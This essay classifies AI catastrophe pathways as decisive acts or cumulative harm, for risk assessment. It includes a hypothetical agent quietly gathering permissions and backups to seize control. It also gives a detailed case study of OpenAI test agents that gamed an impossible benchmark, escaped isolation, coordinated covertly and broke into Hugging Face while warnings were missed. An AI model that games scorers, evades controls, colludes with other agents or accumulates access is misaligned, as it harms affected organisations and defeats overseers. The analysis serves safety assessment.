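# Single decisive acts and accumulated small acts as routes to AI catastrophe

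## Two routes to catastrophe and the three cases they produce

An AI catastrophe is harm that has the behaviour of AI systems as a main cause and is so large that a society, or all of humanity, may not recover from it. It could result from a single action that nobody can undo, or from a great many actions that are each too small to matter alone but add up.

Suppose an electricity company gives an AI agent (a program that acts on its own to carry out tasks) access to the controls of a national grid. In one operation, the agent opens the breakers at every large substation and overwrites the software engineers need to close them. The country has no power for weeks. Water pumps stop, and hospitals run out of fuel for their generators.

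Now suppose a ministry pays disability benefits. A caseworker lets an AI system draft her letters. Her office lets it rank the claims, and later the ministry lets it write the guidance on appeals, because its drafts are better than the staff's. Courts, banks and other ministries make several million similar choices. Each one saves time or money, and anyone who checked it on its own would approve it. Fifteen years later, a new government wants to reverse the benefits policy and finds that nobody understands how the policy works in practice or could run the payments without the AI systems. The same is true of most of what the government does, and nobody can identify a day when it went wrong.

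The grid case involves a *decisive act*, meaning one action, or a burst of actions too short to correct, that is enough to cause a catastrophe. The ministry case involves *cumulative harm*, which becomes severe only through many acts that are each minor.

"Too short to correct" needs a measure, and the measure is *correction time*: the time between a harmful act and the moment when people can find its cause and change it. If the engineers need an hour to notice the agent's commands and cut off its access, then forty commands in four minutes amount to one act, since nobody could have stepped in between the first and the last. Forty commands over forty weeks would give them many chances. (Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses the term low-stakes setting for a situation in which no small number of decisions matters much.)

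For the ministry, correction time is harder to state because it can be short for each act but very long for the total. The office could take back any one delegation next Monday. Taking back all of them would need staff who have retired and skills that nobody has practised for a decade. There would also be no single cause to reverse, because the outcome came from several million reasonable decisions.

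### Splitting cumulative harm by who directs it

Many small acts can also serve a plan. For example, an agent that runs purchasing for a logistics firm might want control of the firm's money and machines. Over two years, it takes steps such as requesting an extra permission, opening an account with a new supplier, storing a copy of its working files on an outside server as a backup, and recommending a contractor who approves requests quickly. Each step has a business reason, but together they give the agent powers that no manager would have granted all at once.

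This is *patient accumulation*, cumulative harm that one agent directs through small steps towards a planned end. The agent can hand some steps to other programs, or to people it persuades or pays, so long as the plan is its own. The ministry's trouble is *unintended aggregate harm*, which many separate choices produce without any agent planning it.

| Case | Number of acts | Who intends the result | When it becomes visible |
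|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive act | One, or one short burst | An AI agent, a person using it, or nobody (an accident) | At once or nearly so, but too late to correct |
| Patient accumulation | Many, each minor | The one agent that directs the steps | When someone connects the steps, or when the agent uses what it has gathered |
| Unintended aggregate harm | Many, from many separate choices | Nobody | Slowly, often when someone first tries to reverse it; possibly never |

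The three cases divide cumulative harm by intent but keep decisive acts together, because intent makes more difference to how cumulative harm can be found and stopped. Intent matters for a decisive act too, since a deliberate attacker will look for the gap in the defences. But whether the agent meant to black out the country or misread an instruction, there is one operation to block and the same few minutes in which to block it. An agent that plans cumulative harm can learn where the limits are, keep each step below them, and stop for a month if somebody starts asking questions. However, somebody who discovers the plan can stop all of it by stopping the agent. The caseworkers and ministries hide nothing and would answer any question honestly, but there is no plan to discover and nobody whose removal would end the process.

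The last row says "Possibly never" because the people living through such a catastrophe may not recognise that anything has gone wrong. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* gives the clearest example, the "desired dystopia", in which much of the population favours the outcome, for instance because people share a deeply flawed ideology. Such a world need not have a sudden rise in deaths or an economic crash, so a risk assessor who waits for a visible incident would wait indefinitely.

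The cases can also combine. The purchasing agent might spend two years collecting access and then use it against the grid in a single night. An assessor has to describe both the long accumulation and the decisive act that follows it.

### Threat models, pathways and safeguards

A *threat model* is a statement of who or what could cause harm, by which pathways and with what abilities. A *pathway* is a described sequence of causes that leads from an AI system's behaviour to a catastrophe. A *safeguard* is anything people put in place to block a pathway, such as a test before release, a limit on permissions, a monitor that raises an alarm, or a law.

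The threat model, pathway and safeguards are easy to specify for the grid. The threat is an agent with control-room access and enough skill to defeat the recovery software. Its commands cause the blackout, which in turn causes water and hospitals to fail. One safeguard would be requiring a human to confirm any command that affects more than one substation.

A threat model for the purchasing agent needs to cover what it can do over time. A description of a single session would leave out its most important ability, which is to remember a goal for two years, or at least pick it up again from notes. The agent can also judge which requests will pass without comment.

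The ministry case fits the threat-model form badly because threat models in computer security normally begin with an attacker, and here there is none. The "who" is everybody who delegates, along with the companies that sell the systems, and the relevant ability is doing the work well. An assessor can still write the pathway down (staff delegate, their skills lapse, and the offices that could object come to depend on the same systems), but it describes an institution more than a machine. Assessments of single AI models miss such pathways partly because nothing in the model's own behaviour looks like a threat.

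### Where the distinction comes from

The contrast between sudden and slow catastrophe predates present AI systems. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted these risks into four classes. In a *bang*, intelligent life goes extinct in a relatively sudden disaster, either accidental or deliberate. In a *crunch*, human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity, his term for a later stage with capacities far beyond those of people today. A *shriek* is a posthuman future that realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. A *whimper* is a posthuman civilisation that drifts, "gradually but irrevocably", until the things we value have all but disappeared. Christiano applied the bang and the whimper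 to AI in his essay *What failure looks like*.

Bostrom classes catastrophes by how the world ends, not by how many acts cause it, so "bang" and "whimper" do not correspond to decisive acts and cumulative harm. He lists runaway global warming as a bang, although the greenhouse gases behind it come from countless small acts. He lists a badly programmed superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human being) twice, as a bang if it wipes out humankind and as a shriek if it takes over and carries out its faulty goals in a posthuman world. A whimper presupposes a posthuman civilisation, so the paralysis of the benefits ministry could not be one. If that paralysis spread to every institution and became permanent, it would be closer to a crunch, the class in which he lists static social arrangements that stop all progress.

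He argues that a whimper may take a very long time to play out, but that early choices may determine whether it happens at all, because it could be hard or impossible to stop once it has begun. Risk assessors therefore cannot assume that slow harm leaves a long time to act. The ministry, for example, might lose the ability to turn back in year six and not notice until year fifteen.

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) made a broader criticism of the field in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*. They largely accepted Bostrom's account of the outcome to avoid, but objected that researchers had studied too narrow a set of pathways to it. Nearly all of these were what they called "one-hit-KO" risks: a nuclear war, a pandemic, a hostile superintelligence. They argued that such an event is sufficient for the outcome but not necessary, because disruptions that nobody would class as catastrophic individually might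 interact and produce the same outcome over a longer period.

To make room for these "boring apocalypses", they borrowed a formula from the study of disasters, in which existential risk equals hazard × vulnerability × exposure. Hazard is the outside source of peril, vulnerability is a weakness within human systems that makes people more likely to succumb, and exposure is the extent and nature of the contact between the two. Nobody has units for these quantities, so the formula is a way of thinking about risk rather than a calculation. It still shows that if a government halves a hazard while vulnerability doubles, the risk stays the same. Unintended aggregate harm would mostly appear as vulnerability, because the delegations at the ministry make the state less able to cope with a peril from outside.

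Liu and colleagues apply this to AI. Unemployment through automation, widespread automated cyberattacks and computational propaganda do not lead to catastrophe by themselves. But they might create enough public distrust to produce rushed and counterproductive regulation, or damage relations between states so badly that governments can no longer deal jointly with other dangers, such as synthetic biology. They think the slow pathways "may well prove" the more common problem. This is a conjecture, and the examples show only how these harms could lead to catastrophe, not how often they would.

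Other work ties the word catastrophe to a single moment. In a 2019 talk, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord described an existential catastrophe as the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. Examples include extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a totalitarian regime able to keep itself in power indefinitely. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes him as understanding catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in sum, and as calling it the point where humanity failed. She reads this as an endorsement of the view that catastrophe happens suddenly.

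That reading is stronger than the wording requires. A regime can tighten its hold over forty years through measures that are each survivable, and there may still be a last year in which people could have removed it. As Ord uses the term, the passing of that year could be the catastrophe, even though thousands of acts led to it. His definition specifies the loss but not how many causes it must have. Kasirzadeh herself notes that Ord, comparing nuclear weapons with climate change, attributed climate change to the combined small effects of everyone's choices.

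It can also be hard to date the loss. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* concludes that an existential catastrophe could, at least in theory, destroy humanity's potential slowly or without anyone noticing. Greaves (2023) surveys rival definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. One question she considers is whether to judge by the final outcome or by the prospects at the time. In a blackout, the prospects worsen and the outcome arrives at nearly the same time. In the ministry case, the two could be many years apart, so an assessor who dates the harm should say which one they mean.

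In Kasirzadeh's *decisive* hypothesis, a superintelligence causes abrupt, large-scale events that lead to human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. In the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller, less severe disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a trigger event causes a collapse from which society does not recover.

Both of her categories are narrower than the everyday contrast between one act and many. A decisive act doesn't require superintelligence, only an agent with the wrong access and enough skill to use it, and cumulative harm can become severe without a final shock, as at the ministry. She also doesn't divide the build-up by intent, so the purchasing agent, a single system taking many steps, has no obvious place in either category. She writes mainly about existential outcomes but allows for a weaker version in which the accumulated harm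 is catastrophic but not existential. Many practical risk assessments work at that level.

### Why an assessor has to sort

A test, limit or law built for one kind of harm can miss another. A developer might test a model before release by asking it to attack a simulated power grid, and the model might refuse every time. That result is evidence about the grid pathway but not about the ministry, where the systems only did what people asked. A cap on the size of each permission would stop the purchasing agent from taking control in a single request, but it could still make fifty small ones. A law requiring companies to report any incident with more than a certain number of deaths would produce no report from fifteen years of delegation. A yearly review of how far a ministry depends on AI might catch the drift in time, but it would be useless against an agent that needs four minutes.

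Kasirzadeh applies the same distinction to governance. She recommends central control for decisive risks, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development and a coordinated emergency response. She thinks accumulative risks need a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share their data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the banking system as a whole. She wants both approaches, arranged in tiers, because each addresses risks the other does not.

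Liu and colleagues warn that closing a single pathway may do little to reduce the overall probability of catastrophe and can give policymakers a false sense of security. A simple technical fix may even make matters worse if a government short of political will adopts it as a symbolic gesture and puts off more demanding changes. An assessment that groups the grid, purchasing agent and ministry cases under "loss of control" creates this risk, because one good safeguard against the blackout would make the whole entry look covered.

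## Deciding whether a pathway is decisive or cumulative

Four questions, asked in order, will sort most pathways.

1. Removal: if any one act had not happened, would the catastrophe still have happened? If the answer is yes for every act, the pathway looks cumulative. If the catastrophe fails without a particular act, the pathway may be decisive.
2. Correction: could people have found the cause and changed it before the damage was complete? If not, the acts form a single burst and count as one, which makes the pathway decisive. If so, they count separately.
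3. Concentration: what share of the total harm comes from the largest act? A share near 100% points to a decisive act, and a tiny share points to cumulative harm.
4. Direction: do the acts serve one agent's end? For cumulative harm, yes means patient accumulation and no means unintended aggregate harm. For a decisive act the class stays the same either way.

The removal test comes first because it requires only a written description of the pathway, but its result is provisional. In the grid case, if the assessor removes any one of the forty commands, the other thirty-nine still black out most of the country, so the pathway looks cumulative. Under the correction test, the assessor merges the forty commands into one act. Removing that act prevents the blackout, so the pathway now looks decisive. An assessor who merges acts during the correction test therefore has to repeat the removal test.

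The benefits ministry is cumulative on every test. Cancelling one delegation changes almost nothing, the office could reverse a delegation next week, no single choice causes a noticeable share of the harm, and nobody directs the whole. While the purchasing agent is still gathering permissions, it differs from the ministry only on the last test.

### Working the concentration test

Suppose a thousand events cost $1 billion in total. If the largest costs $900 million, it accounts for 90% of the harm and the pathway is decisive. Preventing all the other events would save only $100 million. If the largest instead costs $3 million, its share is 0.3%, and the pathway is cumulative because preventing that event would still leave $997 million of damage.

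Between these extremes, no theory fixes how large a share of the harm the largest event must cause for a pathway to count as decisive rather than cumulative. It helps to know what level of harm counts as catastrophic. Suppose the level is $700 million, the largest event costs $450 million, and the other 999 cost $550 million together. Neither the largest event nor the other 999 would reach that level alone. Stopping the largest event would prevent the catastrophe, but so would cutting the cost of the small ones by a little over $300 million. The assessor should record both facts and not force a choice between the two labels.

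The two patterns come from two kinds of probability distribution, which Nair, Wierman and Zwart describe in their textbook *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as earthquake damage or personal wealth, the chance of a value larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. In a light-tailed distribution, such as human height, the chance falls at least as fast as some exponential curve.

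Take n independent losses X₁, …, Xₙ from the same distribution, and a very large total t. The quantity to look at is

P(max(X₁, …, Xₙ) > t) / P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > t).

Losses cannot be negative, so a single loss above a threshold t is enough to push the total above t. For the heavy-tailed distributions in common use, the fraction of totals above t that include such a loss approaches 1 as t grows. Nair and colleagues call this the catastrophe principle. For typical light-tailed distributions, the fraction approaches 0, because many losses have to be somewhat higher than usual at the same time. They call this the conspiracy principle.

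Two independent losses are enough to show the difference between heavy and light tails. If the chance that a loss exceeds x is 1/x (for x of at least 1), the tail is heavy. For large t, the chance that the larger loss exceeds t is then close to 2/t, and so is the chance that the sum exceeds t. About 85% of totals above 20 include a single loss above 20, and about 95% of totals above 100 include a single loss above 100. If the chance that a loss exceeds x is e⁻ˣ, the tail is light, and the share of totals above t that include a single loss above t is roughly 2/(1 + t), which is about 10% for t = 20 and 2% for t = 100.

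When losses are heavy-tailed, a long record of small incidents is weak evidence of safety, because most of the eventual total loss may come from an event that has not happened yet. When losses are light-tailed, an assessor should watch for a rise in the average loss.

The theorem has conditions that AI systems can easily break. It assumes independent losses, but ten thousand copies of one model share the same flaws, and one bad update could raise all their losses together. The total would then be huge and contain no large item, even though the losses had a single cause. The test also assumes that harms add up like dollars. At the ministry they don't, because losing the last person who understands the payments system does far more harm than losing the first. Nobody has a data set of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the tail. The mathematics explains why a total tends to come from one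 large item or from many small ones, but an assessor can't use it to determine which kind of distribution a new pathway has.

### The last straw

In the earlier example of a thousand events, the largest costs $3 million. If harm becomes catastrophic at $999 million, the largest event is decisive under the removal test, because the total without it is $997 million. But so is every other event that costs more than $1 million, and there could be hundreds of those.

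The removal test checks only whether an act was necessary, but a decisive act has to be enough to cause the catastrophe. An assessor should therefore also ask whether any act that the test picks out would have caused the catastrophe if the other acts had never happened. A $3 million event would not have caused it alone. The trigger event in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is also not enough by itself, because a healthy society would survive the same shock.

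The removal test can also err in the opposite direction. If two agents each black out the whole grid on the same night, removing either act still leaves the country without power, so an assessor using the test would classify the harm as cumulative even though both acts were decisive. The assessor can avoid this error by removing, as a group, all the acts that could each have caused the same harm.

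### A long preparation that ends in one strike

An AI purchasing agent that spends two years collecting access and then attacks the power grid in one night resembles a last-straw case, because a final act follows many small ones. But the agent's final act is large and does nearly all the damage. Only somebody with the agent's accumulated access could carry it out, whereas any small shock could have been the last straw.

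If the assessor applies the tests to the two years of preparation and the night of the strike together, the tests conflict. Under the concentration test, the pathway is decisive because the night accounts for almost all the harm, but under the correction test it is cumulative because the firm had two years to catch the agent. It is better to test the preparation and the strike separately.

The preparation needs a different measure, though. It does almost no harm, so a running total of losses would stay near zero until the last night. The assessor should ask instead what share of the agent's *access* came from the largest step. If fifty permissions contributed about equally, there is no single step to guard. If one administrator password supplied most of the access, guarding that password might be enough. (Some long-running computer intrusions follow the same course.)

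### What counts as one act

An assessor who is free to choose what counts as one act can get whatever result they like from the concentration test. For example, an agent can issue thousands of commands in an hour. If the assessor counts each command separately, every share is negligible, but if they count the whole operation as one act, its share is 100%.

In most cases, whether a pathway is decisive or cumulative depends on how long defenders need to correct the problem. Suppose an agent sends 3,000 commands in an hour. If defenders need two hours to find the cause and change it, the commands count as one act. If they need five minutes, the hour contains twelve periods of about 250 commands each, and defenders have a chance to step in after each one. The same behaviour can therefore be decisive against one organisation and cumulative against another. The definition should allow for this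 difference because the danger depends on who is defending.

At this stage, the classification depends on whether anybody could have intervened, not on whether one agent or a thousand issued the commands. Assessors should also write down the unit before they calculate any shares. Otherwise, somebody who wants a reassuring answer can get one by choosing smaller units.

### The attack on Hugging Face, July 2026

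In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The damage fell far short of a catastrophe, but the incident is unusually well documented, and the tests for whether a pathway is decisive or cumulative work the same way if "the intrusion" replaces "the catastrophe".

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to attack software through a specified weakness. OpenAI meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. Many had tasks that seem to have been impossible. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave notes for each other through a shared store of software packages.

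Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the independent account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and one at Redwood Research, organisations that study risks from AI. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They found that between July 8 and July 13, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

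On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early on July 11 agents got a Hugging Face server to return confidential data. At 16:07 UTC that day, they ran their first command on a production worker, one of the server processes that handle uploaded datasets. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrative access across several groups of servers.

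OpenAI reports that by the end, the agents had run code on 41 production workers, taken credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. According to a passage from Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in security writer Bruce Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected to the test. Hugging Face reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it found no tampering with public models, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials.

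#### Removal

The obvious act to delete is the discovery made early on July 11. The share of agents on the board taking part in the Hugging Face work rose from about 20% before it to more than 90% afterwards. Without that discovery, the attack would at least have started later.

The intrusion probably would still have happened without the first discovery. On the same day, agents found a second way to read a worker's memory and a separate way to run commands. Agents also often invented the same thing independently. OpenAI reports that two agents independently took control of their test machines on July 9, and Wijk and colleagues found that an earlier message board had been running for five hours when another agent, unaware of it, started the main one. However, the later discoveries on July 11 came after the first success had drawn hundreds of agents to the target, so they are not independent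 evidence that another agent would have got in. Nobody has rerun the week without the first discovery. On this test, the intrusion leans towards cumulative, with moderate confidence.

#### Correction

OpenAI had weeks to act. Around May 26, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not have to stop. On July 4, the agents' traffic overwhelmed the package store, and investigators then found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The company rebuilt the store, closed the hole and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could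 have responded faster to some early signals.

The July repair illustrates what "find the cause" requires. OpenAI removed one weakness in the package store, but within two days agents were exploiting another. The repair had not addressed the cause, which was the models' tendency to use any tool within reach. Training had strengthened that tendency by rewarding some of the models for solving tasks that way.

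Once the intrusion had begun, there was much less time to respond. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, almost eight days after the first command on a Hugging Face worker, and the company connected the two events only on July 20. Relative to the time OpenAI needed to correct the problem, the whole intrusion was one burst. Hugging Face was faster and shut the agents out on July 13, a little over two days after its server first returned confidential data, but by then the agents had gained most of their access. A large fraction of them had also stopped running at about 01:30 on July 12. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why, so chance may have helped limit the damage.

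#### Concentration

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 attacker actions and sorted them into about 6,280 groups, according to the timeline that Schneier quotes. The largest part's share of the attack depends on how the attack is divided. Each action is about 0.006% of the total. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 actions on July 11, which is 44% of the total. Hugging Face also divides the campaign into two stages, one outside its systems and one inside, and all of the damage to its own systems occurred in the second.

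These are mostly counts of activity, which is a poor measure of harm. A thousand failed attempts may do no damage, while one successful command can expose every password on a machine. The harm from the intrusion was fairly concentrated, because one weakness let the agents run code on production workers and a control script extended their access to more workers. But the script also needed hundreds of later commands to turn that access into stolen code and data. An accurate entry would therefore report high concentration if the unit is a technique and very low concentration if it is a command.

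#### Direction

The agents shared an aim, but no single agent directed them. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. They could have passed by submitting answers they had already worked out.

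Some agents gave orders. The most prominent coordinator sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, but the main organisers of the Hugging Face attack were eleven other agents. Agents also reserved shared equipment, vetoed each other's plans and sometimes ignored the vetoes. It would be a mistake to treat the attackers as one agent, even though about 95% of them were copies of one research model, because the copies had separate tasks and budgets and at times worked against each other.

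The distinction matters in practice because stopping one agent would not have ended the attack. All eleven coordinators had stopped by early July 12, and activity then fell sharply. The drop may mean that the coordinators mattered, but so many ordinary agents stopped at the same time that nobody can separate the two effects. The amount of coordination is also uncertain, because Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts and warn that this may have made the attackers look better organised than they were.

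### Recording a mixed verdict

The tests disagree about this incident partly because the attackers' behaviour changed over time. In May and June, agents with different tasks left notes to get files they needed, and the board grew without anyone planning it. The July 4 outage was a small case of unintended aggregate harm, caused by the volume of their traffic. By July 9, hundreds of agents were working on common projects. The intrusion itself took less than three days.

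| Test | May 12 to July 5 | July 8 to 10 | July 11 to 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | No single note was essential | No single agent was essential | Probably no single discovery was essential |
| Correction | Yes, with weeks of warnings | Yes, but only for a few days | Not by OpenAI; partly by Hugging Face |
| Concentration | Low | Low for harm; a few finds gave much of the access | High by technique, very low by command |
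| Direction | Mostly separate ends | Shared aim, several coordinators | Shared aim, several coordinators |
| Verdict | Unintended aggregate harm | Cumulative, directed by a group | Mixed: one burst for OpenAI, borderline for Hugging Face |

"Directed by a group" is a fourth case, added to the original three. The agents of July 8 to 10 had a plan but no single planner, so they fit neither kind of cumulative harm. An assessor who classed their work as patient accumulation would look for one agent to shut down. Calling it unintended would also be misleading, because the agents were trying to defeat the controls.

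A usable entry states the unit of counting and whose correction time it assumes, then gives a verdict and a confidence level for each phase. It shouldn't average the four tests, because a pathway with two results for decisive and two for cumulative isn't half of each. An average would also hide the fact that the July intrusion left OpenAI no time to respond, while the May notes left it plenty.

When the tests still conflict within one phase, the assessor should list that phase as both decisive and cumulative and look for a safeguard for each. For July 11 to 13, one safeguard would automatically block the first command on an outside system, and the other would detect when hundreds of supposedly isolated agents start to cooperate. Listing the phase twice requires an extra safeguard, but misclassifying a fast attack as slow could mean relying on a review that starts a week after the damage is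 done.

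## Stating the worst case for one act and for many

After classifying a pathway as a decisive act or cumulative harm, an assessor has to state its worst case. For a decisive act, the worst case is the most harmful single output the system could produce on any input. For cumulative harm, it is the most harmful sequence of outputs in which every step looks acceptable to whoever checks it.

In the grid case, the assessor looks for the single command that would do the most damage and the instruction or false sensor reading that would lead the agent to issue it. It does not matter that the agent may receive such an instruction only once in ten years. For the purchasing agent, the assessor looks for the series of requests that would give the agent the most control, where a manager would sign each one. The ministry's worst case is also a series, but thousands of people contribute to it. Their offices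 would approve every delegation in it, and together the delegations would leave nobody able to run the payments.

Let h(x, y) be the harm from output y on input x. The worst act is the output, on any input, with the largest h(x, y). For a sequence of n steps, let H be the harm from all the steps together, and let c be the most harm a checker will let through in one step. The worst sequence is the one with the largest H among those in which no step does more harm than c.

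Steps can do far more harm together than separately, so H can exceed n × c, and the assessor can't find the worst case by multiplication as they could if harms simply added up. Reading customer records does no damage by itself, and neither does emailing a supplier, but an agent that can both read the records and email outsiders can send the whole customer database to a stranger. Checking permissions one at a time misses this, and checking combinations soon becomes impractical. Fifty permissions make 1,225 pairs, 19,600 groups of three and more than two million groups of five.

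Recent work on AI agents describes the same problem. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) points out that a harmful objective can be split into requests and actions that are each plausible, so that the intent is clear only over the whole run. *TRACE* (2026) adds that the evidence may also appear late or be scattered thinly through ordinary material.

An agent's run can go wrong without an attacker. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains 596 records of agent runs, averaging 24 steps, in which the instructions were harmless and nobody interfered. The 430 risky runs contain 978 risky steps, a little over two each, so most steps in a typical risky run were fine. That ratio partly reflects the method, since the team made most of the risky runs by inserting one to three faults into safe ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 80 out of 100 at telling risky runs from safe ones, but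 only 36 at finding the risky steps and naming the exact type of fault. The second task is more demanding, so the scores are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a model can often detect that a run went wrong without being able to locate where.

### Why good average behaviour is weak evidence

Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees rely on trial and error. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that nearly all these guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable. The usual method adds up the payoffs from each round, so later good decisions can make up for an earlier bad one. Plaut and colleagues instead define each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, and multiply the payoffs to get the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

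Suppose one agent runs a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe in each of 10,000 rounds. Its average payoff is 0.9999, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round is about 37%. A second agent is safe in 9,999 rounds and certain to cause a catastrophe in the remaining one. Its average payoff is also 0.9999, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe is zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two untried actions, one leading permanently to good outcomes and the other permanently to bad ones, and it can learn which is which only by trying. Some researchers avoid the problem by comparing the agent with the best it could still do after its earlier errors. By that measure, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, because nothing it does makes any difference. Inspectors at the benefits ministry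 could make the same mistake if they compared this year's service with the best that the present staff could provide. They would find nothing wrong in year fifteen, because the people who could have done better have retired.

Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor for help. They prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking at a steady rate or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case. It can ask less and less often, with its extra risk shrinking to zero, if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and if what the mentor showed to be safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. The second condition is hard to meet on a power grid, where a command that is harmless at noon could be disastrous at the evening peak. To meet it, the agent's description of the situation would have to include whatever makes the same command safe at one time and dangerous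 at another.

A good average can be misleading for a sequence of acts. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends that testers report violations per step and per run, because systems that look safe on average can still produce rare but catastrophic chains of actions. The problem is worse when an agent deliberately keeps every step small, since a low average is then a sign that the plan is working. At the ministry, the average improves as the trouble grows, because each new delegation produces better letters than the staff wrote but leaves the staff with less practice.

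### Christiano's low-stakes argument

In some settings, average behaviour is enough. Paul Christiano described one in 2021 under the name "low-stakes alignment". (An AI system is aligned if it does what its developers and users intend.) In this setting, all that matters is the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain. Christiano wanted to separate the problem of finding a good training objective from the problem of ensuring that a model never fails badly on a rare input.

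The argument has five parts:

1. The system receives inputs x₁, …, x_T and produces outputs y₁, …, y_T, so it makes T decisions.
2. U_t(y) is the expected value of the future if the system produces output y at decision t and makes aligned decisions from then on.
3. ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the most that a single choice of output can change U_t. It is a limit on the cost of the worst single act.
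4. k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. Developers can train the system on everything up to decision t before it makes decision t + k.
5. The goal is to lose no more than order ρk√T of value, compared with a system that was aligned throughout.

The delay k is correction time measured in decisions instead of hours. Because each U_t assumes aligned decisions afterwards, the losses from separate decisions add up exactly. Suppose an aligned system would achieve a value of 1, and the actual system makes three poor decisions that reduce the best achievable value to 0.998, then 0.997, then 0.993. The losses are 0.002, 0.001 and 0.004, which add up to the full shortfall of 0.007. A standard result about online learning, in which a system keeps training on new data while in use, shows that this sum grows at most in proportion to √T, much more slowly than T.

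"Order" leaves out a constant that depends on the details of training. Suppose that constant and the total value at stake are both 1, k is 1,000 and T is 100 million, so √T is 10,000.

| Most that one decision can cost (ρ) | Worst loss during one delay (ρk) | Worst loss with no retraining (ρT) | Christiano's bound (ρk√T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One billionth | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| One ten-thousandth | 0.1 | 1 (everything) | 1,000 |

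With ρ at one billionth, the system loses at most 1% of the total value. With ρ at one ten-thousandth, the bound is a thousand times the total value, so it doesn't limit the loss. The system could destroy a tenth of all value before the first retraining.

Even when ρ is tiny, the guarantee depends on fast correction. The bound improves on having no retraining only if k is smaller than √T, which is 10,000 decisions here. A service that makes 100 decisions a second reaches that number in less than two minutes. If its developers need a week to retrain it, k is about 60 million and the bound is useless.

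Running the system for longer also raises the bound on the total loss, even as it lowers the bound on the average loss per decision. If ρ stays at one billionth and k at 1,000, but T rises from 100 million to a trillion, the bound on the total rises from 0.01 to 1 while the bound on the average falls by a factor of 100. Christiano finds the slow growth of the total reassuring, because the loss eventually becomes small relative to a long deployment. That holds if the value at stake grows with the number of decisions, but a lower average doesn't protect a fixed stake, such as a country's ability to govern itself.

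### What the argument assumes

The argument starts by assuming a perfect objective, meaning that developers can measure U_t exactly and train on it. Christiano accepts that they can't, partly because some effects of a decision appear only years later. He settles for a system that does as well as an aligned one in expectation, given what people know at the time.

It also assumes that something like the √T result holds for neural networks. The result has been proved for convex losses, which are bowl-shaped, so training can't get stuck in a false minimum, but neural networks' losses aren't convex. Christiano expects something similar to hold anyway, because whatever makes training difficult should hold back an aligned model about as much as an unaligned one. This is reasonable but unproven. The system must also be unable to corrupt its own training or seize resources before the next retraining.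 The definition of "low-stakes" assumes this, so an assessor has to establish it separately.

It would be easy to get ρ wrong for the purchasing agent. In its first month, one bad request does almost no harm if the agent behaves well afterwards. After two years of collecting access, the agent could black out the grid with one command. ρ has to cover every decision, including the last, so an assessor who measures it only at the start will get a figure that is far too low.

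Christiano warns that low stakes do not remove all danger. He imagines a world so full of safeguards that any big change has to happen in small steps over thousands of days. If people can't understand what the AI systems are doing, the situation can still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces". The ministry is in a similar position. Its ρ is tiny, and its developers may retrain the system every week. But if they train it to write drafts that caseworkers like, the objective leaves out the skills the caseworkers are losing, and each retraining makes the system easier to depend on.

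*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer might make a setting low-stakes. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. This one covers an agent that does AI research inside an AI company. During training, two AI systems debate a question and a human judge decides which is right, a process meant to reward honesty. The developer then argues that the agent makes errors in only a small fraction of cases and that those errors are tolerable where the agent is used.

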